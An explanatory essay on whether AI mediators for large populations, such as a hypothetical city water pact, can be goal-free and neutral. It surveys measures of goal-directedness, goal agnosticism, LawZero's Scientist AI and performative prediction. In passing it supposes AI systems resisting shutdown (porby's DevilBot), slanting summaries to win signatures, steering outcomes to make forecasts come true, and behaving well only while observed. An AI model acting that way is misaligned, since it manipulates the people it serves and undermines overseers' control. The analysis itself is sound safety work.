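# Whether AI mediators can be goal-free and neutral when coordinating large populations

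## AI mediators for large populations and the two claims made for them

An AI mediator is an AI system that stands between two or more people or groups and shapes how they exchange information, bargain, decide or coordinate. Most current designs run on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers, companies and some public agencies are interested in AI mediators for very large populations because software can read submissions from an entire city, while a human mediator can listen carefully to a few dozen people at most.

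*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which language models facilitated live text chats among small groups. The 879 participants decided how to split money among charities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but that public institutions lack the staff, procurement rules, auditors and laws to use them responsibly.

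Proposals for AI mediators that serve large populations often claim that a mediator can be both goal-free and neutral. A goal-free mediator has no preferences of its own about outcomes in the world, whatever purposes its designers or users have. A neutral mediator does not favor some of the people it serves over others. A system can have either property without the other, though the two are easily confused because a mediator with no preferences seems to have no reason to take sides.

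### A city and its water

In a hypothetical city of a million residents, the reservoir no longer refills in dry years. Households, a few factories and the farms on the city's edge all draw on it, and the farms hold old contracts that entitle them to a fixed amount. The council wants a water-sharing pact that sets out who gives up how much, at what price, and what happens to anyone who takes more than agreed. It hires a company to run an AI mediator. The company is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that builds, configures or runs the system.

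The mediator might only collect views, by asking each resident to write a paragraph and answer a follow-up question or two. It might also summarise a million paragraphs in ten pages for the council. It could match parties, such as a farmer who would sell part of her allotment and a factory that would buy it. It could propose terms, gather objections and redraft. It could recommend that the council sign a particular version, or that a household water its garden on Tuesdays. Once the pact is in force, the mediator could judge disputes, such as whether a factory has broken its limit.

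Summarising a million paragraphs may be no safer than drafting a pact, because people scrutinise the draft but hardly anybody checks the summary against the original text. If the summary leaves out the people who complained about leaking water mains, the pact will probably not address the leaks.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for combining the opinions of 1,000 residents. The organisers seat them at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator looks for a statement that each table can accept. It then groups the tables in tens and looks for common ground among the statements in each group, and finally does the same across the ten groups. With a million residents, the scheme would take six rounds and produce 111,111 statements. A resident would need to read only six of them to follow the path from her own table to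 the final text, which is an advantage over a single enormous summary.

The scheme could also lose minority views. If one resident in ten holds a view and these people are spread across the city, each may be the only person at a table of ten who holds it. If the tables' first-round statements leave the view out, it won't reach later rounds. The scheme is still a proposal. The experiments behind it used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements, with groups of no more than five, and Tessler and colleagues themselves worry that statements for very large groups could be short and bland.

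### Why agreement might become cheaper

Consulting the public well is slow. Tessler and colleagues cite the United States' revision of its rules for allocating donor kidneys, in which patients, doctors and experts argued over the trade-offs. The new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. They connect the problem to the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma". A large vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but involves little deliberation. A carefully run citizens' panel offers equality and deliberation, but only to its few members. Open online forums let many people argue, but organised interests can dominate them.

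Economists call obstacles like this "Coasean transaction costs", after the economist Ronald Coase. In a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, Obadia (2026) lists them as the costs of finding the right people to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing what everyone agreed, and argues that AI is collapsing them. In the water case, a farmer and a factory might both gain from a trade worth $500 but not make it because a lawyer would charge $2,000 to draw it up. They would trade if the fee were $5. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has proposed letting AI agents strike such bargains on people's behalf.

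Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes these tools most concretely in its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). In its sketch of "fast facilitation", a system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, returns a summary with a proposal, and revises it as they approve or complain. Another tool searches in the background for people who ought to know each other. For negotiation, each party gets an AI delegate, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral third system that receives confidential information from every side without passing it on. A factory negotiating with farms over water, for example, could tell this system the minimum it needs to run without revealing that figure to the farms. Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes still gain by misstating their position, even to a confidential mediator.

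AI could also help enforce the pact. Monitoring software could check water meters and report only whether each user complied, and oversight software could compare the council's public statements with its internal records. When a dispute arises, a clause in the pact sends it to an AI adjudicator, which gathers documents, takes evidence from each side, explains its ruling and can release money held in escrow. The parties can still appeal to a human. Forethought wants these adjudicators to be "verifiably neutral", meaning that they are neutral and that the parties can check this. It says the full version needs more fairness and neutrality than anyone can achieve today. Even a system that met this standard would have to earn people's trust before they agreed to be bound by its rulings.

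These designs exist only on paper, and no one has measured their savings. The argument that software reduces the work of reading, drafting and record-keeping seems sound to most people who have used it. It is much less clear that software makes the result easier to trust, which may be the larger difficulty in a pact among a million people. Easier agreement can also do harm. Forethought warns that the same tools would help companies fix prices and plotters plan coups. The city's farms could use them to agree on a price for water that no household can afford.

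### The software underneath

A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. After "the reservoir is nearly" it might give "empty" 60 per cent and "full" 30 per cent. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. The model uses a neural network, which has many layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and training adjusts these weights.

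Developers begin with pre-training. They run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and each time it gives too little probability to the word that came next, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to raise that probability. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, lists two further stages: fine-tuning on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and an alignment stage that moves the model towards human preferences and safety requirements.

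The alignment stage often relies on a reward model, which predicts how much a person will approve of an output. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual method. People rank several outputs, and developers train a separate model on those rankings to score new text. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A mediator can also use a reward model while mediating, to estimate how a farmer would rate a draft of the pact, based on a paragraph the farmer wrote.

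The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. In pre-training, it is the error in predicting words, and in reinforcement learning, it is the reward score. The trained system does not necessarily pursue that quantity itself, just as a student drilled for an exam does not necessarily care about marks once the exam is over. Having a training objective is therefore different from having a goal, though people often use "objective" and "goal" interchangeably.

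Developers can also turn a model into an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey for policymakers, describes this as connecting the model to tools such as memory and a web browser so that it can plan and act towards goals that users usually supply. The city could therefore buy a program that answers one question at a time, or an agent that works for weeks towards a signed pact. The claim of goal-freedom is much easier to believe about the question-answering program.

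### Where a mediator stands between the parties

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) offers three useful questions for classifying any intermediary, human or artificial. The first is whether it is a representative, acting for one party, or a go-between, moving back and forth among several. A lawyer should be a representative. A matchmaker is a go-between, and so is Iago, who turns Othello against his wife in Shakespeare's play. The second is whether the intermediary serves the people it stands between, itself, or a third party. An honest matchmaker differs from Iago on this second question. The third is how far the intermediary *constitutes* the relationship, by determining what is possible within it. The answers to all three are matters of degree.

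The idea of constituting a relationship comes from Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). Social relations consist of communication and interaction, so whatever carries these makes up part of the relation. Some carriers are passive, but others change what people can do to each other. Lazar's example is a virtual world in which Meta made it impossible for one avatar to enter another's personal space, instead of forbidding users to grope one another's avatars. If the city's residents never talk to each other and see only the mediator's drafts, the mediator constitutes nearly all of the negotiation, and no resident can choose "repair the mains first" unless a draft contains it.

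Kapoor and colleagues class today's online platforms as self-interested, constitutive go-betweens, and would prefer agents that each represent a single user. The water mediator is a strongly constitutive go-between, and being goal-free doesn't determine whose interests it advances. Lazar points out that when people speak of an algorithm's power over others, they usually mean the power it gives to those who design or deploy it. A company that hopes to sell water meters to the city can configure even a goal-free mediator so that every draft requires new meters. Lazar also notes that intermediaries shift power among the people they connect, so residents who write fluently might gain at the expense of those who don't, even if no one at the company intends it.

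Kapoor and colleagues use "neutral" only for intermediaries that carry content without shaping it, so a mediator that drafts terms is not neutral by definition. People who call a mediator neutral usually mean something weaker, that it shapes the deal without favouring anyone. This weaker claim is worth testing because the definition doesn't already settle it.

### Each claim without the other

A coin has no goals, and people toss one because they expect it to be fair. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people. The coins landed on the side that had faced up at the start 50.8 per cent of the time. This bias had been predicted from physics, because most people make the coin wobble, and a wobbling coin spends slightly more of its flight with the starting side up. The bias varied a lot between people,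 and one person's flips landed on the starting side 60 per cent of the time over 2,800 flips.

Suppose the city settles 10,000 small disputes between farms and households by coin toss, and the clerk habitually starts every flip with the farms' side up. Coins land on their starting side about 50.8% of the time on average, so the farms win about 5,080 disputes and the households 4,920, even though nobody intended to favor the farms and the coin has no goals. Correcting the bias doesn't involve goals either. Bartoš and colleagues found an even split between heads and tails when the starting side varied, so the clerk need only choose the starting side at random.

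Language models can go wrong in the same way. Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may predict some people's preferences less accurately, for example those of people who write in non-standard English. A mediator that relies on such predictions would serve these residents worse, even if it had no preference about water.

In the opposite case, a referee badly wants a fair match, and acting on that goal makes her more even-handed. The philosopher Bernard Gert shows in his encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* (2005) that the goal need not even be fairness. He defines a person as impartial towards a group in some respect if who gains or loses within that group doesn't influence what the person does in that respect. Gert imagines two baseball umpires who call some pitches differently because one likes high-scoring games and the other likes low-scoring games. Both umpires are impartial between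 the teams, but not between pitchers and batters.

A mediator with the goal of getting the water pact signed by spring could be impartial between farms and households and still press whoever gives way most easily. So the council has to say among whom the mediator should be neutral, and about what. Gert's definition also counts the clerk's coin as impartial, because the coin would have favoured the households if the clerk had turned it over. The households might reasonably answer that they still lost the extra cases, so promising neutral motives is different from promising neutral results.

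Neutrality also isn't always what the parties are owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a father who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom he has already promised to one of them. The toss is impartial, but most people would call it wrong. The farmers, with their old contracts, could raise the same objection to a pact that gave every user an equal cut.

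The two claims also call for different evidence. To check for neutrality, the council can compare how successive drafts treat farms, factories and households, or swap the names on two submissions and see whether the result changes. A system that passes these tests could still have goals, because the fair-minded referee would pass them too. To find out whether it has goals, the council would have to ask how the company trained the system and how the system behaves when its answers can affect what happens next.

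## What it means for a system to have no goals

A company that promises the city a mediator without goals could be referring to any of four kinds of goal: the purpose of the people who built the system, its training objective, a preference it learned during training, or an instruction someone gives it during use. No product could be free of all four, so the council needs to know which ones the promise covers.

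### Four places where a goal can sit

Everything that people make has a designer's purpose, so the mediator could be goal-free at this level only if nobody had built it for a reason. The company wants the city to renew its contract, and the council wants a signed pact before the next dry summer.

Every trained system also has a training objective, but not every objective refers to events in the world. Pre-training compares the model's predictions with existing text, so events in the city can't change the score. The company could instead train the mediator on thousands of simulated negotiations and reward it whenever the parties sign an agreement. For a training objective, "goal-free" can only mean that it doesn't refer to outcomes such as a signed agreement.

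A learned preference is a tendency a system has regardless of what anyone tells it to do. If raters gave high marks to warm, harmonious statements during training, the mediator might smooth over the farmers' objections even when the council has asked for a plain list of disagreements. It would be goal-free at this level if training had left it with no preference for particular results. This is what people usually mean when they say that a system has no goals of its own, and it is the hardest of the four to check because nobody writes learned preferences down.

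The instruction is much easier to inspect. If the council tells the mediator to "find agreement on who gives up how much", success depends on what a million residents do. If the instruction is to "list the objections to clause 4 in the order they arrived", the mediator only has to produce a piece of text, which it can finish without anyone in the city changing their mind. If the council made only requests of this second kind, the mediator could be close to goal-free at the level of instruction too.

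There is some evidence that an instructed goal stays largely in the instruction. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model from the Qwen family lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found that some of the model's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier text, kept track of the current job. Three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model began to write the code for a job, a decoder built on 122 of these heads described that job correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

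As it wrote, the model kept returning to the list of jobs and comparing it with the code so far. It did not appear to carry the goal forward. In one test, when the model was about to start a new job, the researchers changed what 250 of the heads read from the list, while the other heads still read the original. The model switched to the substituted job about 94 per cent of the time.

Sen Sharma and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to having a goal. Some philosophers think an intention has to persist as a single state until the agent carries it out, and the model has no such state. Others require only that something inside the system represents the goal whenever the goal affects behaviour, and the model meets that standard. If mediators work the same way, replacing "find agreement" with "list the objections" would replace most of the goal. However, the tests covered short coding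 jobs, and models of this size did not reliably stick to a goal when the researchers put obstacles in the way.

An instruction may also fail to override what the system learned earlier. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move across a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The instructions explained what keys were for, but the only task was to reach the square. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards it. Where two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time, and it reached the goal square slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71 against 76 per cent). A mediator told to report disagreement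 could similarly drift towards compromise.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

People disagree about whether systems have goals partly because they disagree about what having a goal involves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a permissive answer, which he called the "intentional stance". On this view, people may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) argues that this view implies there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only a better or worse fit between the system and that description.

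MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They compare two predictions of its behaviour. One treats the mouse as an imperfect cheese-seeker and gives 80 per cent to the cheese end. The other treats it as a coin and gives each end 50 per cent. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the cheese-seeking prediction gave to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same figure for the coin:

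(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that wandered at random would score 0. If the mouse chose the cheese eight times out of ten, that record would be about seven times as probable under the cheese-seeking hypothesis as under random choice. The same arithmetic would apply to a mediator that, eight times out of ten, picked whichever of two drafts people were more likely to sign.

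On this measure, a system that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, so a mediator that prevented every deal would count as strongly goal-directed. A system always scores zero for a result it cannot affect, but this does not apply to the city's mediator, because its drafts plainly affect whether people sign.

The best-known objection to treating goals as predictions is that the test is too easy to pass. Economists and AI researchers often represent a goal as a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how good it is, and any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* recounts the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's example of a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the consequences of its twitches and 0 to everything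 else.

Shah was answering people who inferred from theorems about rational choice that advanced AI would pursue goals. The inference matters because, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explains, AI systems that pursued goals very competently would probably be better than people at getting what they aimed for, so any mismatch with human goals would be a serious risk. If every object maximises something, the theorems alone cannot show that such systems are coming. It would also follow that no mediator could be goal-free, so the term would be useless for telling mediators apart.

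The *Comment* develops the reply that we should ascribe a goal to a system only if doing so makes prediction shorter or reduces the computation it takes. The twitching robot has no goal by this test, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it at least as accurately as a far longer program that models the whole world, works out what each possible twitch would cause and picks the twitch with the right consequences. A chess program does have a goal, because somebody who asks "what would I do here if I wanted to win?" will predict its moves much faster than somebody who works through its code by hand.

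I find this reply mostly convincing, but it makes goals depend on who is doing the predicting.

A commenter on the post pointed out that many people without technical training can best understand a laptop as pursuing some goal, yet they have no reason to fear their laptops. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because behaviour usually fits several similar goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. A mediator whose drafts win signatures might likewise be aiming at signatures, approval, or the end of the conversation, and the difference would show only when those goals required different actions.

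Their other reason is that MacDermott and colleagues' method models one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice are racing for the same cheese, each has to reason about the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. It would be far harder for a mediator among a million residents, many of whom adjust what they say to what they expect the mediator to do. A council could still use the behavioural test in small, controlled exercises, but it couldn't calculate a goal score from the live negotiation.

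### LawZero's account: breaking a symmetry

LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, wants a stricter notion because it is trying to build a system that predicts without having goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts in *The Scientist AI*, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A mediator that can only hand text to the council has few affordances, while one that can email residents and release money from escrow has many. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and to favour behaviour that brings them about. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that removing any one of the three would greatly reduce the danger.

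Under one definition, a goal-directed agent is one that breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine does this when it prefers winning to losing. By this definition, a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, has no goal if it learns from the data in the standard way, but it has a preference if its developers artificially give one class double weight.

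Suppose that, for the water pact, a classifier uses residents' comments to estimate the chance that each writer will refuse to sign. Of 100 comments that look much alike, 40 came from people who refused. Under standard training, the classifier scores best by estimating 40 per cent for each. If the developers count every refusal twice, the data are weighted as 80 refusals and 60 acceptances, and the best-scoring estimate rises to 57 per cent. A mediator that redrafts whenever the estimate is above 50 per cent would now redraft for these residents, which it would not have done under standard training.

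This standard catches special weighting that the behavioural test could miss. But the result depends on what one treats as symmetric at the start. If each person who refused had sent in two comments, the classifier would have answered 57 per cent without any special weighting. Fornasiere and colleagues accept something like this when they call a pure text predictor free of goals *relative to its training corpus*. A mediator could therefore pass their test and still favour whoever wrote most of the text.

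They also say that a predictor can easily acquire goals. These can come from reinforcement learning, from tuning a model to follow instructions, or from the software that surrounds it in use. Even plain prediction can produce them, because people pursue goals when they write, and a model that imitates them in a setting with a goal will often act as they would. LawZero's remedy, which is separate from the definition, includes keeping feedback about the effects of the model's answers out of training.

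### Goal agnosticism

A third account allows a system to pursue goals some of the time. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (porby, 2023) calls a system "goal agnostic" if it has no *unconditional* preferences about the state of the outside world. The simplest accurate description of such a system is that its only preference is to turn inputs into the right outputs. Since it fully controls its own output, it has no reason to change the outside world to satisfy that preference.

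Porby imagines a box with a switch that selects one of two programs. The left setting runs InertBot, which does nothing. The right setting runs DevilBot, which tries to produce the text that will lead to the worst possible results. The box has no unconditional preference about the world, because what it pursues depends entirely on the switch. It therefore meets the definition so far, but it is obviously unsafe. Once somebody flips the switch to the right, DevilBot will probably stop them from flipping it back.

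For this reason porby adds a further condition: if the system's behaviour is sampled at random, the chance that it is pursuing some goal in a capable and dangerous way must be negligible. Porby compares a language model to a switch with 10<sup>500</sup> positions, only one of which is DevilBot. That makes accidents unlikely, but it does little to stop people who deliberately look for that position. Porby concedes that goal agnosticism does nothing by itself to stop misuse, and thinks that strong systems of this kind would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

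A commenter on the *FAQ* raised a different worry, that a very capable system with no goals of its own might have no reason to check for side effects. The city's mediator could draft a pact that everybody signs but that empties the reservoir in three years, because no one asked it to consider effects that far ahead.

Porby argues that training would produce a system like this, using the example of a model that learns to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the aim of losing pieces influences the model's predictions of ordinary games, those predictions get worse, and training reduces that influence. Each aim therefore remains only in the conditions where it helps prediction. Internet text comes from millions of people who want different things, so hardly any preference could help with prediction everywhere.

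The timing of feedback also matters. A language model could make later words easier to predict by choosing a slightly worse word now. Word-by-word training discourages this because it penalises the worse word immediately and gives no credit for the later gain. A reward for the total number of correct predictions in a whole conversation would encourage it. Likewise, a mediator rewarded only when residents finally sign could learn to slant an early summary so that later drafts meet less resistance.

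Porby offered these as expectations about training and had no proof that real models meet the definition. The *FAQ* also acknowledges that tuning a model into a helpful assistant may give it some values that don't depend on a particular prompt, and it treats heavy reinforcement learning with distant rewards as an added risk. Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train agents to finish long tasks, so the argument fits a raw text predictor better than it fits the products a city could buy.

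### Five test cases

The three accounts agree on some simple systems and part ways on the ones that matter here.

| System | Does ascribing a goal help predict it? | Does it prefer one outcome to another? | Is it goal agnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly | Yes | Yes, if a person sets the dial |
| Market price of water | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Traffic light on a timer | No | No | Yes |
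| Language model playing a stubborn farmer | Yes, during the scene | The character does | The model may be, the character isn't |
| Mediator told to "find agreement" | Yes | Yes | The model may be, the working mediator isn't |

People say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, and this predicts when the heating will come on. "It turns the heating on below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts the same thing, so describing the thermostat as having a goal adds little. However, MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares the goal description with random switching, and the thermostat would score close to the maximum. Under LawZero's definition, the thermostat does favour one temperature over another, but it has almost no agency because it has no intelligence and can operate only a single switch.

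A market price already coordinates large populations. If farms and factories can trade their water allotments, the price rises when buyers want more water than sellers offer, and thousands of people adjust their use in response. LawZero ties having a goal to making a choice, and a price makes no choices, so it has no goal by that standard. The traders do have goals, so the answer changes if one asks about the whole market. Porby similarly argues that one has to specify what is being judged when discussing AI, since a training process that steers towards a result can produce a goal-agnostic model.

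The traffic light shows that a designer's purpose does not determine whether a system has a goal. Engineers install the light to prevent crashes, but one on a fixed timer would keep changing at an empty crossroads, and its behaviour can be predicted completely from the timer. If the engineers replace it with a system that watches the queues and picks whichever timing shortens them, the best way to predict the new light is to assume it will do what cuts waiting times. The new light has a goal by both the behavioural test and LawZero's, though it was installed for the same purpose.

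Whether a language model playing a stubborn farmer has goals depends on whether we consider one scene or all its conversations. During the scene, the quickest way to predict its next line is to ask what a stubborn farmer would want. That assumption doesn't help predict what the model does across all its conversations, because an hour later it may be playing the factory owner. The farmer's goals belong to the character, but they can still have effects outside the conversation if, for example, the character can send emails.

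A mediator told to "find agreement" is in the same position, except that its role lasts for months and reaches a million people. Its drafts are best explained as attempts to get people to sign, and it favours a signed pact over a failed one. Porby accepts that an agent built on a goal-agnostic model will almost certainly not be goal agnostic itself. So while the instruction is in force, the mediator has a goal on all three accounts.

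An instructed mediator could lack a learned preference about the outcome. It would then push for agreement only because the council had asked for it, stop when the council asked for something else, and favour no particular version of the pact. This is a narrower promise than "no goals", but a company could conceivably keep it. The council could partly check it by giving the same model the same submissions with the instruction "set out the strongest case against signing" and seeing whether the result still nudges readers towards a deal. This check can reveal a preference more easily than it can rule one out because, as Arghal and colleagues note, a system with unwanted goals may behave well whenever doing so serves those goals.

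## Whether a system that only predicts can mediate without steering

A council that can't be sure what preferences a mediator has learned could look for one trained in a way that shouldn't give it any. LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed plan for such a system. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, such as "more than half the farms will sign if extra water costs $2 a tonne", and leave every decision to people or to code that people can inspect. The plan deals reasonably well with the worry that training could introduce goals, but less well with the problem that people who hear a forecast about themselves may act on it.

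### From claims to probabilities

LawZero starts with the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts every record before training begins. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The program records almost everything else as something somebody said, with the source and date attached. "The farms need 40 million litres a day" would become "the farmers' association wrote in March that the farms need 40 million litres a day". *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The dataset records the company's statement but leaves open whether the product is safe. A water mediator would need something like this, since every party has a reason to overstate its needs.

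To explain the association's letter during training, the system has to assign probabilities to the farms really needing that much water and to rival explanations, such as the association asking for more than it needs because it expects to bargain. Meter readings and crop areas elsewhere in the data would help it judge between them. A model that imitates such letters learns to write like somebody who wants water, but LawZero hopes that a model that explains them will learn why people write them without coming to want water itself. Repeating a claim should also do less to make the system believe it. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a system trained this way would mostly learn more about the people making them.

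The probabilities come from a neural network, which LawZero calls the estimator or, in its later work, the Predictor. It approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with broad prior beliefs and updating them on the whole dataset by the rules of probability. Nobody can compute this exactly for statements about a city. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a sample query, "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the answer 0.05. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest if it depends only on the prior and the data, and not on the answer's own effects, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

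The method helps least with questions of value. Bengio and colleagues argue for the system's accuracy only on claims that are definitely true or false, and they don't promise that it would converge on moral truth. The estimator could predict how many farmers will call an equal cut unfair, but people would still have to argue about whether the cut is unfair.

### Training without feedback from the world

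A forecaster who can affect events can cheat by making its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. To avoid rewarding this behaviour, consequence invariance requires that no part of training reward, penalise or select a version of the estimator because of what its answers led to or might lead to. The requirement covers the training objective, the rule that adjusts the weights and the choice of which saved version to keep.

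The company therefore couldn't run two versions for a summer and keep the one that produced more signatures. Nor could it keep the one that made fewer errors in live use, because a version can reduce its errors by making residents easier to predict. It could add the summer's events to a later estimator's dataset as ordinary observations. The estimator can also forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training scores those forecasts only by how well they fit the existing evidence.

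Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Training is consequence-invariant if swapping the labels of futures that the prior treats as equally likely given the past makes no difference to how training treats one estimator compared with another. They illustrate this with a point that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the estimator's forecasts. An estimator that satisfies the condition can't draw the point towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It can draw the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. If the best outcomes for the farms and the households mirrored each other in this way, the condition would rule out a steady pull towards either, but it would allow a steady pull towards the midpoint, which the farmers with old contracts would not regard as neutral.

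### Proposing, checking and withholding

An estimator only answers questions, so something else has to come up with explanations and draft terms. Fornasiere and colleagues give this job to a generator, and let its output through only if the estimator approves. In their view, the generator doesn't have to be neutral and may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral component evaluates them afterwards. Computer scientists have long used this arrangement, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

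Using a verifier to check a generator's output suits proofs better than negotiations, because a proof is either valid or invalid and the verifier can reject the invalid ones. If a generator wrote 50 true statements about the pact, all helpful to the farms, every statement would pass a check for accuracy. The council would need a separate check on which true statements the generator included.

Ordinary program code, the "scaffold", controls whether an answer is released. The estimator compares the odds of some harm if the answer goes out with the odds if the system stays silent, and the scaffold withholds the answer when the difference is too large. In LawZero's toy case, a user asks whether certain steps would yield a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the chance at 55 per cent, but the system withholds this figure because there is a 30 per cent chance that releasing it leads to harm. People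 choose which events count as harm and where the threshold lies. The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries its own risk need separate analysis. The water pact may be such a case, because residents who hear nothing may assume that nobody else is joining.

### What LawZero has built so far

The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains definitions, requirements and proofs, and reports no trained system. It specifies what the data-sorting program must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In late 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* still described LawZero as trying to develop such AI.

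The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator, meaning one that would raise the odds of a chosen harm too far even with the safety check in place. The limit is the largest share of dangerous estimators among randomly initialised ones with similar error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. To suggest how small the share might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of estimators make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

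That figure is tiny almost entirely because it assumes the errors are independent, which the theorem doesn't. A single misconception about how vulnerable people respond to flattery could cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either number in the theorem. They exclude misuse by people and the safety of agents that developers build on the estimator from its scope, and they have not yet studied how several estimators interact. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about the language-model mediators that a city could buy today.

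### Two accurate forecasts

Suppose LawZero succeeds completely and the city gets an accurate estimator with no preferences. The council wants to know what share of residents will join the pact, and it will announce the answer. Residents don't want to cut their water use if few others do. If the announced share is below 50 per cent, 10 per cent join. Otherwise, 80 per cent join.

| Announced share | Share that joins | Squared error for the total share | Average squared error per resident |
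|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |

The forecasts of 10 and 80 per cent would each come true if made, so accuracy about the total gives no reason to prefer either. Yet the choice between them decides whether 100,000 or 800,000 people join, and so whether the city has a working pact.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply the general theory. A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) for the pattern of outcomes once people act on its predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on an outcome Z. The performative risk is the average error a model makes in the world that it helps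 to create:

PR(θ) = E<sub>Z∼D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(Z; θ)]

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model θ<sub>PS</sub> meets a different condition:

θ<sub>PS</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>Z∼D(θ<sub>PS</sub>)</sub>[ℓ(Z; θ)]

A model is stable if no other model would have predicted better in the world that this model produced, so retraining it on the new data changes nothing. The test for optimality compares how well each model predicts in its own world, so a model can also score better by producing a world that is easier to predict.

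Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is 72.2 per cent, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 75 per cent, even though the chance of heads is then only 72.5 per cent. It has a lower average squared error (0.2000 against 0.2006) because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

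In the water example, 10 and 80 per cent are both stable. If training scores the total share, both are also optimal. If it scores a forecast for each resident, as in the last column of the table, only 10 per cent is optimal, because residents are more predictable when nine in ten stay out than when eight in ten join. An estimator trained towards the lowest performative risk would then make the pact fail without having any preference about water. If the higher share were 95 per cent instead of 80, the same scoring would favour the pact. The company's engineers could decide the city's water policy by choosing an error measure, probably without noticing.

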